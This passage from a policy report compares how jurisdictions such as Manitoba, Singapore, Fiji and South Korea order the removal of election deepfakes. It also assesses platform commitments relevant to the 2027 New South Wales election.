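| Jurisdiction | What officials can do | Who receives the order | Consequence of disobeying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manitoba, Canada | Issue a stop notice | The person distributing the deepfake | Fine of up to C$20,000 a day |
| Singapore | Direct the removal of a banned deepfake | A social media or internet access service | Fine of up to S$1 million |
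| NSW | Apply to the Supreme Court for an injunction | Whoever the court names | Contempt of court |

Manitoba's Commissioner of Elections issues the province's stop notices. The fine for ignoring one grows daily, so a person who ignores it for the last ten days of a campaign could owe C$200,000. That is a strong incentive for a local party to comply, but not for someone running an anonymous account overseas, who can ignore a stop notice as easily as a NSW summons.

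The Singapore law deals with this problem better because its Returning Officer can direct the company carrying a video to remove it, without officials first having to find out who made it. For the fake confession in NSW, that could save most of a week.

The disadvantage is that an official can suppress political speech before any judge reviews it. In a close election, governing parties might press for the removal of genuine but embarrassing footage, and an official with only an hour to decide could get it wrong. A fast appeal would reduce this risk. Fiji adopted rules for one in July 2026 (The Fiji Times, *Electoral Commission adopts fast-track rules for false statement appeals*, 2026). A person who receives a direction from the Supervisor of Elections about a false election statement can ask the Electoral Commission to review the direction, and the Commission must decide within 24 hours.

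NSW could adopt a similar arrangement. The Commission could order a platform to hide a suspected deepfake temporarily, and a judge could review the order the next day. Allowing removal before a hearing would still restrict political communication, so the law would need to be limited to realistic material and have a short expiry date.

South Korea has a longer ban, which since 2024 has prohibited election deepfakes in the 90 days before polling day. An equivalent period in NSW would begin on 13 December 2026 instead of about 22 February 2027. This would give authorities time to deal with an early deepfake before people voted, but it would not help with one that first appeared on the last weekend. It would also put satirists at risk for more than four times as long.

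Removal powers can also apply outside elections. David Pocock's federal bill would let the eSafety Commissioner send removal notices to social media and hosting services over unauthorised deepfakes of anyone's face or voice. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed changing copyright law to give people a similar right to have imitations taken down.

Before the Scottish and Welsh elections of 2026, election officials in Britain and the Home Office were planning a pilot of software to detect deepfakes of candidates, according to a Guardian report cited by Roth and Gotsis. The Electoral Commission in Scotland had also asked the government to consider giving it enforceable takedown powers. Without those powers, the software would let officials find a deepfake sooner, but they would still depend on the platform to remove it.

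### What the platforms have promised

Jeff Pope warned that the AEC has no power to contain a deepfake of the prime minister taking a bag of cash. The NSW Commission is in a somewhat better position because it can tell a platform that such a video breaks a specific law. But unless the Commission gets an injunction, the platform decides whether and when to remove the video.

In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, adopted a voluntary accord in Munich on the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. They committed to preventing and detecting such material and responding swiftly to incidents. A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed their actions. According to Roth and Gotsis, the review found that some companies had shared evidence of what they had done, but that vague reports and a lack of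 independent verification made progress difficult to assess. The accord's title refers only to the 2024 elections, so it offers little assurance to NSW voters in 2027.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create for elections, for example by marking realistic deepfakes prominently. A platform that has built such a system for Europe could use it in NSW at little extra cost, but the NSW offences do not require it to.

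Australia's own code of practice on disinformation and misinformation is not legally binding. The Australian Communications and Media Authority, the federal media regulator, monitors how companies follow it. In an August 2025 report covering only 2024, the regulator said the companies generally had systems to detect and label AI-generated misinformation. It planned to publish its findings on the 2025 federal election in late 2026. At the same pace, its report on how companies handled deepfakes in the 2027 NSW campaign would not appear until 2028.
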